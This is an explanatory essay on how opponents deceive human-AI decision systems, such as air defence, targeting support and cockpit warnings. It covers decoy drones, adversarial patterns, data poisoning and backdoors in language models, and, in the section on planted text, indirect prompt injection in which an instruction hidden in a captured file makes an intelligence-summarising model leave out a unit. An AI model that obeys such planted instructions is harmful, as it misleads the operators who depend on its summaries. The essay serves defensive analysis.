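# Deceiving human-AI decision systems in contested environments, and uncertainty-aware models as a defence

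## What hybrid decision systems are and how they can be deceived

In a hybrid decision system, a person and an AI or automated system reach a decision together. Usually the system advises and the person approves. An air-defence crew works this way with a computer that labels radar contacts, as does an airline pilot with a flight management system. The operator is the person who reads the system's output and accepts, checks or overrides it. In a contested environment, an opponent interferes with sensors, communications, data or people, and may cause a bad decision without touching the weapon or the aircraft.

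Engineers have long protected human-AI decision systems against breakdowns and honest mistakes. Protecting them against deception is harder. One proposed defence is an uncertainty-aware model, which gives an estimate of its uncertainty with each answer so that the operator can spend limited time on the doubtful cases. How well this works depends on where the opponent interferes and whether the interference also affects the uncertainty estimate.

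### One radar track, from sensor to action

Suppose an aircraft is approaching a missile battery or a warship, and the crew must decide what it is before it comes too close.

In Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, the decision starts with a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically. The radar detects and identifies targets and feeds the results to a computer control station, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains. The computer uses repeated radar returns to build a track, a running record of one object's position, course and speed. The crew can also use the object's electronic emissions and "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically.

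A model then assigns the track an identity. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Patriot with Aegis, its counterpart on US Navy ships. In both systems, operators can label the track friend, unknown or hostile themselves, based on its location, speed, emissions and IFF reply, or they can let the software assign the label by preset criteria. A classifier trained on past tracks could add a confidence to the label, such as "hostile, 85 per cent".

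At the next stage, the display, Aegis can automatically remove tracks that fit the criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. This leaves the crew fewer tracks to watch, but if the software removes a real aircraft's track, the operator won't see it and can't check it.

How much the operator decides depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies threats and a person orders the engagement. In automatic mode, the software fires on whatever meets the set parameters unless a person stops it. The system can fire, hold fire or wait, and it still depends on sensors after firing, since a Patriot missile in flight can receive new readings by radio.

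Each link relies on the output of the one before it, so a false radar return can lead to a launch even when the model is faultless, the display is clear and the operator is careful.

### Confidence, uncertainty and reliance

The number beside the label helps the crew only if it matches the facts over many cases. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right: if the classifier gives a hundred tracks the label "hostile, 80 per cent", about eighty of them should turn out to be hostile. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

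P(answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p* that it reports. This is a property of a whole population of cases. A calibrated classifier still gets individual tracks wrong, and a good result on ordinary air traffic gives no assurance about traffic that an opponent has arranged.

A model's prediction may be uncertain because of the data or because of the model's training. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training would not remove it. At long range, for example, a small jet and a cruise missile may give radar returns too similar to tell apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it is high for unfamiliar inputs, such as a new type of drone that was absent from the classifier's training data. The crew needs to know which kind it faces because the remedies differ. A reading from another sensor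 may resolve an ambiguous return, but running the same model again will not help identify the unfamiliar drone. Methods for estimating these uncertainties vary in quality and in how much computation they need.

Other terms describe the operator's behaviour. Reliance is how far the operator acts on the system's output without checking it. A crew that fires on every "hostile" label without asking for a second source relies on the classifier completely. High reliance may be reasonable if the system is good and time is short. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. A crew shows this bias if it keeps treating a track as hostile when a friendly pilot has just reported from that position. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert, from errors of commission, in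 which the person follows an incorrect recommendation.

Deferral means passing a case from the model to the operator because the model is too uncertain. For example, a classifier leaves a track labelled "unknown" and refers it to the watch officer. Deferral is the most direct use of an uncertainty estimate, and it assumes that the officer has the time and independent information to do better than the model.

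### Use in 2026

Military targeting is now the main case. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Much of that growth came with the war against Iran that began on 28 February. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a formal programme with a permanent budget.

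Part of Maven's output comes from a large language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. They warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage operators to defer too much. Operators can easily mistake precision for certainty, but a target's coordinates can be exact to the metre even when the record of what stands there is old.

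Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how such a system might combine intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, then give the analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. The chain is the same as for the radar track, but with many more inputs and far more processing before the results reach a person. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover these systems, because they recommend force but leave its use to a person.

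How much that person can do is in dispute. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so how much each factor contributed remains unknown.

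*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the other adopters of AI decision support, and notes reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

In civil aviation the partnership is older, and manufacturers divide authority between pilot and software in different ways. Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus software sets hard limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing's gives warnings that the pilot can override. The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed each step of the chain. Ice on parts of the aircraft led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, a flurry of alerts obscured what was happening, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall.

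A driver-assisted car puts a similar demand on people with far less training. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. US regulators later examined nearly a thousand Autopilot crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts and controls through a software update, which came with an optional text summary but no training.

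### Accidents and attacks

Both crews and machines have made errors in air defence. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft in descent. In 2003 the Patriot system itself misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire cases, an operator had confirmed the engagement based on the wrong label.

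In the most recent case, in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea and shot it down, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. The ship's IFF equipment had faults, according to the military news site Task & Purpose, and the ship and the air wing had trained together less than planned. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

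These were accidents, and designers usually guard against accidents by adding a second check that fails for different reasons. As an invented example, if a classifier misreads one track in a thousand, a separate check errs once in a hundred, and the faults are independent, both go wrong together once in 100,000 tracks. Real faults are never fully independent, as the *Gettysburg* case shows, but random faults are at least not aimed at the weakest points in the defences.

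An attacker looks for tracks that the classifier misreads. After finding one kind, the attacker can present it every time, so a one-in-a-thousand error becomes nearly certain. If the same false signal also feeds the second check, that check no longer lowers the chance of error. The classifier's average accuracy on ordinary cases has not changed, so a test on those cases can miss the danger.

Attackers also adapt to defences. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) describes a history of published defences that appeared to work against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. It therefore calls for tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and plans around it. Defences based on uncertainty need to be tested in the same way.

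Attacks on these systems can be simple. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that sent inputs it was unsure of to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model misreads them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using mathematical optimisation. Deferral worked as intended in those 100 cases, but the sample includes only attacks that left the model unsure, so it doesn't show how many others the detector confidently accepted as legitimate.

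An operator may be unable to tell at the time why a label is wrong. An outdated database entry can put a building on a target list, and so can one that an opponent has falsified. The difference shows later, because an attacker who succeeds will probably try again.

### What attackers want, know and control

An opponent may want the air-defence crew to take a wrong action, such as firing a missile at a friendly aircraft or a decoy. The opponent may instead try to prevent any action by making a hostile track pass as friendly or as clutter. Delaying the crew can work just as well, if the system labels the track correctly but too late for an interception. The opponent may also use repeated false alarms to erode the crew's trust until they ignore or switch off a working system.

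NIST's categories cover much of this. An integrity violation makes a model produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies people timely and reliable access to the model, and includes attacks that raise its energy use and latency (the time from receiving an input to producing a usable output). A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data, which may help prepare another attack. NIST has no separate category for an operator's loss of trust, because it classifies attacks on the model itself.

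In *Position*, a paper on human factors in attacks on AI-assisted decisions, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that fooling the model is not enough, because the operator must also accept the false output. They also describe a loop that works against the attacker, in which conspicuous errors lower the operator's trust, the operator stops relying on the model, and further false outputs lose their effect. An attacker who wants to cause a wrong action must therefore introduce errors without losing the operator's trust, a tension that Fan and colleagues explore in a simulation of attack timing. An attacker who wants the operator to abandon the system can exploit the same loop by making the errors conspicuous.

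Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and NIST explains that analysts make it to test a system against the worst case. Secrecy gives limited protection, since adversarial examples developed on a substitute model often work on the real one.

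NIST also lists what an attacker may control, including the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs during use, and access for queries. An opponent of the air-defence crew always has some control over inputs, because he decides what flies and how. To change the training data or the code, he needs access to the supply chain long before the engagement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways count both routes as adversarial compromise. An attacker can spoof sensor data during operations, which means sending a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real, or he can corrupt the training data or plant hidden behaviours in the model beforehand. He may also study the crew, and Fan and colleagues point out that he can exploit predictable habits, such as a steady threshold for trusting the model.

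Research on adversarial examples has concentrated on the model and rarely considered the human. Fan and colleagues started with a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They kept the 5,719 whose titles or abstracts contained at least one of 15 words such as "human", "trust" or "confidence". They then scored each abstract by its similarity in meaning to descriptions of six human-related topics, applied a threshold of 0.4, and checked the results by hand. Only nine papers, about one in a thousand of the original list, dealt meaningfully with human factors. They classed these under trust, human perception, and ethical and social implications, with none under effects on decision-making or the human in the loop.

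The count comes from keyword and similarity filtering and is probably too low. It would omit any paper that discusses the operator at length but not in the abstract, and any paper missing from Carlini's list. Fan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues that tested both human readers and a diagnostic model on adversarial medical images, yet their table shows no human-related paper for 2021. Even if the filter missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true share would be only about one per cent.

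## False data at the sensors and data feeds

An opponent can feed a hybrid decision system false data without breaking into it, by flying an object that resembles a weapon, putting a pattern on a real object so that a model misreads it, or tampering with the records and reports that the model draws on. Spoofing GPS signals, which gives a receiver a wrong position, is a related method. Russia routinely uses decoys against Ukraine. The evidence for adversarial patterns comes from researchers' tests, and the claim that data corruption can serve as a weapon still rests largely on argument.

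### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. Since 2024 Russia has sent cheap imitations along with the armed drones, mostly the foam-and-plywood Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both imitations carry a Luneburg lens, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026).

A radar sends out a pulse and measures the echo. Most of the energy that reaches a small foam drone passes through it or scatters in other directions, so the echo is faint. A Luneburg lens is a ball that bends radio waves more strongly towards its centre, which brings an incoming wave to a focus on the far side. A reflective layer there returns the wave through the ball, and it leaves as a narrow beam pointed back at the radar. Engineers describe the result as a larger radar cross-section, the apparent size of an object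 as judged by its echo. For a given radar,

received power ∝ σ / *R*⁴,

where σ is the radar cross-section and *R* the distance. The drone's real size and its cargo appear nowhere in the formula except through σ. A small empty drone with a lens can therefore return as strong an echo as a larger armed one at the same distance.

Maurin repeats media reports that 50 per cent of the drones are decoys. The figure needs checking because he runs a company that develops decoys, as he discloses. The page he links to, Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, quotes the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, giving a lower share. The 50 per cent figure may be older, since Glavnoe's *Even Russian decoy drones contain Western electronics* (2024) gives about that share for October 2024.

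Research based on official counts supports an estimate that 40 per cent of the drones Russia launched against Ukraine in late 2025 were decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched in December were strike drones, leaving 2,066 decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation puts the decoy share for the same month at 38 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that 4,335 of the 6,583 drones launched in April 2026 were strike models from Russia's main drone factory. The remaining 34 per cent is the maximum share of decoys, since it may include armed drones built elsewhere. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the decoy share in large attacks in 2026 at 35 to 40 per cent.

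The mix of strike drones and decoys also changes from night to night. Anokhin finds that strike drones can make up 80 per cent of a small attack but a smaller share of a mass attack. On the night of 5 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones. About 300 were strike models, so most were decoys.

The 40 per cent figure may already be out of date, but newer figures are harder to find. Ukrinform's *Ігнат* (2026) reports that Ihnat said in September that Russia still mixed decoys with armed drones. Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026) reports that by November jet-powered models made up as much as 95 per cent of the drones on some days, but it gives no share for decoys.

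The Indian think tank CAPSS (2025) estimates that a Gerbera decoy costs about $10,000. A Shahed costs $35,000 according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, and $20,000 to $50,000 according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), so the decoy costs perhaps a fifth to a half as much. CAPSS's claim that a Gerbera is ten times cheaper than a Shahed doesn't fit these estimates. An interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, and the most expensive cost millions. A defender who fires a $300,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends thirty times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500 according to Maurin, a quarter of the decoy's cost.

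A defender can run out of interceptors even when the exchange of costs is in its favour. CSIS judges that Ukraine has kept that exchange favourable overall but has run down its expensive Western interceptors, and Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, describes an acute shortage of interceptors by August.

It is less clear whether the decoys help the armed drones get through. Anokhin's hit rates are lowest in the mass attacks. On the night of 26 December the rate was 4.8 per cent of all drones launched, against 17 per cent for the whole month. But those attacks usually include missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones' more important purpose there is to exhaust the defences before the missiles arrive. Also, many of the more successful attacks hit places near the front or the border, where flights are short. With these other factors involved, the decoys' effect can't be isolated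 using drone hit rates.

The operator's screen shows a track with a plausible echo, speed and course. Even on a second look, the operator may not be able to tell a decoy from a Shahed. The Ukrainian outlet Espreso notes that the decoys copy the Shahed's delta wing and flight pattern, and relays a report that newer designs can also imitate its sound, heat and appearance. A camera at close range could pick out the decoy's smaller, cruder airframe, but Russia takes advantage of cloud, rain and fog, according to Ihnat. The defender has also already committed an interceptor drone by the time it is close enough to film the target.

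Even when the crew correctly identifies a drone as a Gerbera, they can no longer assume it is unarmed. A new version has a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres, according to the Ukrainian military intelligence analysis reported by Rushton (2026) in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. The idea of hiding weapons among decoys is older. ABC News' *Operation False Target* carried an Associated Press investigation of such a plan in 2024.

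A calibrated confidence figure would be of limited help to the crew. Suppose that 60 per cent of tracks are armed and that the sensors can't tell them apart from decoys. A calibrated classifier then gives every track a 60 per cent probability of being armed. If an armed drone would do $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $1.2 million per track, and it makes sense to fire a $300,000 missile at each one. Forty of every hundred missiles still go to decoys. (The damage figure is invented, and the calculation ignores shortages, which make each missile worth more than its price.) The uncertainty is aleatoric for the radar. A sensor that can distinguish armed drones from decoys would reduce the waste, and so would a cheaper interceptor.

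None of this proves that decoys fool automated classifiers. Maurin calls that effect "my proposal, not an observed result." He suggests that a new decoy may work during a "window of first exposure", until confirmed examples reach the training data and the retrained system recognises it. He also suggests that even a decoy the system rejects may use up analysts' attention or computing capacity. Both hypotheses are sensible, but the war has so far shown only that defenders use interceptors on decoys.

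### Patterns that mislead a model

A decoy drone can fool a radar, a person and a model, whereas an adversarial example exploits how a particular model computes its answer and may not fool a person.

Take a simple classifier that separates tanks from trucks in images of *n* pixels. It multiplies each pixel value *x*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

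A positive score means "tank" and a negative one "truck", so the decision boundary lies at *s* = 0. Suppose every pixel changes by a small amount ε, up or down, and all the weights have the same size *m* but different signs. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about ε*m*√*n*. If someone picks the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by ε*mn*, which is √*n* times as far.

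For an image of 10,000 pixels, the directed change shifts the score about 100 times as far as random noise does. With ε = 0.01 and *m* = 0.1, the noise shifts the score by about 0.1 and the directed change shifts it by 10. An image with a comfortable score of 3 for "tank" is still classified as a tank after the noise but as a truck after the directed change, even though no pixel changes more in one case than in the other.

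*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) argues that small changes to an image can fool modern networks because, although the networks are not linear, they often behave nearly linearly for such changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) adds that models also learn faint patterns that predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to people. Two models trained on similar data can learn the same patterns, which helps explain why an attack on one often works on the other. A good record in rain, haze and sensor noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist such attacks.

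An attacker who alters a real object can't adjust each pixel of the image, because the lighting and the camera's distance and angle keep changing. A printed pattern has to work across many views, so it is usually large and easy to see.

Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of production cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they carried over poorly to others, and overall success was much lower than earlier laboratory work had suggested. A likely reason for the lower success is that many of the cars remember a sign once they have detected it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work continuously as the car approaches, because a single correct reading defeats it. This memory helps less against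 a fake sign, which may need to fool the system only briefly.

*FlyTrap*, by Xie, Fakih, Lu and colleagues (2026), tested drones that use a camera to follow a person automatically. The person carried an umbrella with a printed pattern that made the tracking software misjudge the distance, so the drone flew closer, in some cases near enough to be captured or crash. The attack worked on commercial drones as well as on systems whose software the researchers knew in full. The tests used consumer drones at short range, so they don't show whether a printed pattern would still work against a military sensor that sees a vehicle as a few dozen pixels from several kilometres away.

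In the umbrella attack, a person watching the video would see someone open a strangely patterned umbrella and the picture grow. If a model labels a tank as a truck, an analyst who looks at the image will usually see a tank with something odd painted on it. A missed detection is worse, because an analyst who opens only the flagged images will never look at that one.

Adding a different type of sensor often helps, since ink that misleads a camera has little effect on a radar echo. However, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang, Sun and Yu, 2023) describes a patch that fooled visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. A second model fed by the same camera gives weaker protection than a second sensor, because both models rely on shared patterns. An attacker may also target the model's stated confidence rather than its label.

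### Corrupted data and planted text

An opponent has more time to tamper with stored data than to deceive a sensor, because decoys and patterns have to be in front of the sensor at the right moment. Bresnick and Probasco argued in November 2026 that armed forces may come to corrupt data on purpose, now that AI analysis draws on so much of it, and that this could also have far-reaching effects on how civilians use data. On this view, data is itself a target, like a radar station or a fuel depot. Corrupting a dataset can affect every decision that draws on it, which gives it a wider effect than hiding a single vehicle under a camouflage net.

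The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) contrasts data poisoning with propaganda. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data, ready-made models or stores of knowledge. Propaganda works only if people read it, but the user of a poisoned tool may never see the false material, only its later effect on an answer.

The crude form of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on training examples so that a model learns to classify some tanks as trucks. A backdoor attack is more selective: the poisoned examples teach the model to respond wrongly only when a certain trigger is present, such as a marking on a vehicle. The model then passes ordinary tests because the test images don't contain the trigger.

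A very large training set protects a model from poisoning less than its size suggests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. After a trigger phrase, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. A subtle, believable falsehood might be harder to plant.

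Writing on poisoning military models is mostly advocacy. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, urges the United States to poison rivals' AI systems covertly, but cites no case of anyone doing so. Conti concedes that poisoning would make misidentification more likely without guaranteeing it, and that China and Russia are working on defences such as vetted data sources and anomaly detection. He also thinks the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. A poisoned system could also kill civilians, with the blame falling on whoever poisoned it. The lack of public cases is weak evidence either way, because a successful operation would be secret and the victim might attribute the errors to a bad model.

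Planted reports, however, do have a wartime example. In January 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and wanted to know who held a certain trench. Knowing that Russian forces were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner leaving a bunker there to search the trench. The Russians had checked the report, as a careful operator should. Checking can expose a planted report, but here it also gave away their position.

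By Maurin's account, the call deceived people, but nobody knows how a model would have treated it. A decision support system that takes in intercepted communications would receive such a call as one more input. The operator would see a summary or a marker on a map, without the voice and circumstances that might have made a listener suspicious. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that US officials already find the information environment "much less transparent" than it was and expect AI to make it worse.

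An opponent can also plant text in bulk. OODA Loop's *Information integrity is a national security must* relays reports that Russia publishes false material online so that AI models will absorb and repeat it. Tests of how well this works have produced different results. In March 2025 the news-rating company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found disinformation in only 5 per cent of answers, mainly on subjects about which reputable sources had published little. They attributed it more to this lack of reputable material than to deliberate grooming of the models. Both tests used models that are now old. If the lack of reputable material is the problem, it is a serious one for intelligence work, because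 analysts often ask about villages or units that hardly anyone has written about.

Planted text can also contain instructions. A language model that summarises intelligence receives its own instructions and the collected documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An instruction in a captured file to leave out a certain unit may therefore change the summary. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The operator would see a fluent summary that omits the unit. He may find the instruction in the original document, unless its author has hidden it from human readers, but people use summaries to avoid opening every document.

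Written words can also deceive a system through its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz, Sun and colleagues (2026) put misleading signs in front of models that interpret both images and language. In one test, lettering on an ordinary car led a drone's tracking system to mistake it for a police car, and attacks on that system succeeded up to 95.5 per cent of the time. Human inspection would help here, because a person can read the words and question whether they belong there.

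### How false data spreads

Linked aircraft, ships and batteries usually exchange finished tracks, because raw sensor data would take up too much of the radio link. A track might list a hostile drone at a certain position, perhaps with a confidence level. The receiving platform can't examine the radar echo it came from. If a decoy deceives one radar, every unit on the network may show the same false drone, including units whose own sensors have never been near the decoy.

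A system can mistake repetition for confirmation when several reports come from the same sensor. Suppose that a "hostile" report is four times as likely when the object is hostile as when it is not, and that the command post starts from even odds. One report raises the probability that the object is hostile to 80 per cent. Two independent reports raise it to 94 per cent, and three raise it to 98 per cent. But if a ship and a battery have only passed on what one deceived drone sent them, the three reports are one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 80 per cent. A system that treats them as independent will show 98 per cent. An operator who asks for a second source will only get the same drone's report by another route.

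*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with cars that share sensor data. One malicious vehicle sent false data to make others perceive objects that weren't there or miss ones that were, and the attacks succeeded in more than 86 per cent of simulated scenarios. When the honest vehicles compared which areas each saw as free or occupied, they detected 91.5 per cent of the attacks, with false alarms in 3 per cent of cases. This defence requires another vehicle with a view of the same place, which a lone drone far ahead of its own forces does not have.

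Corrupted datasets spread more slowly than false tracks and are harder to recall. Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* points out that civilian and military users mix, reuse and share modern datasets, so poisoned data rarely stays in one military system and may reach civilian infrastructure or humanitarian work. Two models from different suppliers can then give the same false answer because both were trained on the same bad records. A command post can count each observation once if its tracks are labelled with the original sensor. Datasets need a similar record of where each item came from, and an operator would need to see it before treating agreement between two models as confirmation that the answer is correct.

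## False alarms and misleading displays

False data usually reaches an operator as an alarm or a reading on a screen, and the alarm or display may be working as designed. If an attacker sends an aircraft's radio altimeter a false echo that resembles fast-rising ground, the terrain warning should sound, and a technician who tested the warning afterwards would find no fault.

A false alarm calls for action against a danger that doesn't exist. A misleading display can show the wrong position, speed or path without setting off an alarm, so the operator has to notice the error unprompted. It can also show normal readings while an attack damages the monitored equipment, which gives the operator no reason to look further.

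### Three attacks on airline pilots

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, recruited 30 pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been until recently. Each pilot flew a half-hour route alone in a simulator four times. The first flight was for practice, and each of the other three included an attack on a different system. The experimenter played the air traffic controller and pressed buttons on the pilot's orders, but gave no advice.

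One attack set off the ground proximity warning, which sounds when an aircraft closes on terrain too fast. The "pull up" alarm sounded when the pilots were about 500 feet above the ground on a safe final approach. Twenty of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing and climbed away, and they described the choice as automatic. The other ten landed with the alarm sounding. Seven of them had recognised it as false, and five of those seven said the good weather let them ignore it.

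The alarm sounded again when the 20 pilots returned for a second approach. Eleven switched the system off, and eight landed despite the alarm. The other pilot climbed away again and switched the system off on the third approach. None of the 12 who switched it off would have trusted it later in the flight.

The collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first announces traffic and then, if the other aircraft comes closer, orders a climb or descent that the pilot must begin within seconds. Some of the pilots said they normally received at most one such order a year. In the simulator, the attack was meant to trigger ten such orders in one flight by creating false aircraft on a collision course.

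Almost all the pilots obeyed the system's orders at first. Twenty-six eventually reduced its alerting, typically after four or five orders. By the end, 15 were receiving traffic announcements without orders, and 11 had the system on standby, which turns it off. Three of the remaining four suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to reduce them, and the fourth didn't know that the simulator allowed it. Six pilots made manoeuvres of their own to avoid the false traffic, and two flew back to the departure airport. One pilot compared the effect to "crying wolf", and 28 of the 30 thought the attack had made the flight less safe, partly because a sudden climb or descent can bring an aircraft close to real traffic and set off alerts in other aircraft too.

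The third attack gave pilots a false glide path. The glide path is the radio beam that an instrument landing system uses to guide aircraft down to the start of the runway. The false one had the normal slope but led to the far end, where an aircraft might not have room to stop. No alarm sounded. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots abandoned the approach, on average at 930 feet and with a little over a minute left to touchdown. Many said everything had looked fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, whose colour shows whether an aircraft is too high. The other four also noticed the problem, corrected their path by eye and landed.

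On later approaches, six of the 26 landed by eye, and eight kept the landing system's sideways guidance but ignored the glide path. The other 12 switched to another kind of guidance. Nine of those 12 chose a GPS-based approach, which would have helped an attacker who was also spoofing GPS.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often airline crews would react in each way. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, so they were probably more suspicious than a crew on an ordinary flight, and Smith and colleagues regard their reactions as a best case. But each pilot flew alone with generic controls, and 26 of the 30 felt limited by the set-up. All the pilots also faced the attacks in the same order, so an early attack may have changed how they reacted to a later one.

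### Obeying a warning or switching it off

A false warning can harm an aircraft because the pilot may obey it or may stop using a safety system that still works. Training pilots to avoid one of these responses can make the other more likely.

Suppose a crew has no means of checking a terrain warning. Obeying it makes sense if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* is the loss from ignoring a true one, and *c* is the cost of obeying. Smith and colleagues give fuel costs that come to about $216 for an abandoned landing and a second approach in a Boeing 737, at January 2019 prices. If a crash would cost $200 million (an invented figure), the crew should obey any warning that has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Even if delay and extra workload make obeying a hundred times as expensive, the threshold rises only to one in ten thousand.

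Pilots are therefore right to obey a warning first and question it later, but an attacker can exploit this rule repeatedly. A hundred false alarms in a row would hardly change the calculation for a crew in cloud. A pilot who can see flat ground and the runway is better off, because seeing them brings *p* close to zero. Most of the pilots who switched off the terrain warning said they were sure of their position.

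Collision alerts are harder to handle. Obeying one is riskier, since the manoeuvre may lead towards real traffic, and pilots can't rule out an aircraft hidden in cloud by looking out of the window. The pilots also had no checklist for false collision alerts, which helps explain why their responses varied so much. The 15 who kept the announcements but switched off the orders found a reasonable compromise, which was possible only because the system has an intermediate setting.

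An attacker has to keep transmitting only until the pilot switches the warning system off. The aircraft may then fly on without protection from real terrain or traffic, even after the attack stops. Smith and colleagues treat the pilots' decisions to switch systems off as reasoned attempts to remove a distraction. Designers could limit the harm with a control that silences a warning for one approach and then restores it.

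### Student pilots with false GPS readings

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. The researchers left out air traffic control and the automatic checks that might have caught the spoofing, so detection depended on the pilot.

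In one scenario, false distances, times and headings led a flight bound for a small airport at Fort Myers, Florida, towards the international airport to its south. In another, during an approach to Tampa in bad weather, the display showed a false heading towards the wrong one of two parallel runways and a speed that was too high. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off from Daytona Beach. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, without GPS, so the false speeds resemble a sensor fault more than GPS spoofing.

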